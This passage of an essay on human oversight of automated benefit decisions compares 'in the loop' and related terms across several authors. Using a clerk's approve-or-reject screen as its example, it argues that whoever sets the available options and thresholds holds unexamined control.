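More importantly, the old terms indicate what happens if the person does nothing, and some of the replacements don't. If the clerk is ill for a week, 1,000 people receive no decision, but if she had only a veto, they would receive refusals that nobody had read. Neither the nine roles nor trivial monitoring separates these cases. Baum and Laux's gate and switch do, but for a single decision they are close to the usual meanings of "in" and "on", more strictly defined.

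Waiting isn't always safer. A claimant who hears nothing for a week may miss her rent, whereas a prompt refusal would at least let her appeal. The terms identify the default outcome, but someone still has to work out which outcome does more harm.

People don't use the old terms consistently, as the European guidelines and OpenRouter's settings show. A stricter definition can't prevent this, because a company can misuse "gate" as easily as "in the loop". Describing the decision in plain words helps more, as in "A clerk must approve every refusal, and nobody checks payments".

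### Who writes the options

Even that sentence leaves out what the clerk can do besides approve. Suppose that of her 200 drafts a day, 150 concern claims that clearly break the rules, 20 contain a mistake by the software, and 30 concern claimants who forgot to send a document. She should ask those 30 for the document, but her screen only lets her approve the draft, in which case they lose the benefit over a missing payslip, or reject it, in which case they wait for a caseworker, perhaps for weeks.

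A third button marked "ask for the document" could help up to 30 people a day. With or without it, the clerk is in the loop and a gate for refusals, and she could have the same corrective role. Only Chiodo and colleagues' computational scheme distinguishes the two cases, because with the third button her answer could send the software back to work with new information and change the result. That is an advantage of the scheme, but it takes the questions she is asked as given, so it can show that she has too few choices without identifying who decided to give her only two.

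Baum and Laux come close to naming that person. In their taxonomy, someone who sets the limits on a live system and can revise them is on the loop in the anticipatory sense, and the idea could extend to whoever designs the clerk's screen. But if the supplier designed the screen once for 50 different offices and won't change it, their definition treats the choice as design, which the taxonomy excludes. Crootof and colleagues would want regulators to look at the supplier too, though none of their nine roles involves deciding which options someone else can choose from.

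The problem is clearest in the proposal that nominally gives people the most control. In Natarajan and colleagues' "AI in the loop", the AI may present a person with a summary, a set of "possible allowable actions" and their likely consequences. The person then chooses an action, and Natarajan and colleagues describe her as fully in control. But if the list omits a treatment, a doctor can choose it only if she thinks of it and the software lets her enter it. They ask designers to consider bias in the model and its data, which could explain why a treatment is missing, but they don't ask who may add one.

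At the benefits office, the threshold limits the clerk's choices as much as the buttons do. If the official raised it from 40 to 45 and this produced another 60 drafts a day, the clerk would have to work faster or let a backlog grow. Those 60 claimants would have been certain of payment under the old threshold, but now they could be refused. The clerk couldn't return them to the group that is certain to be paid, and her screen wouldn't show that the threshold had changed. Green's institutional oversight would at least make the agency defend such a threshold in public before using the software.

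An inspector could first ask the clerk when she last wanted to do something the screen didn't allow, then find out whom she told and whether that person had the power to change it.
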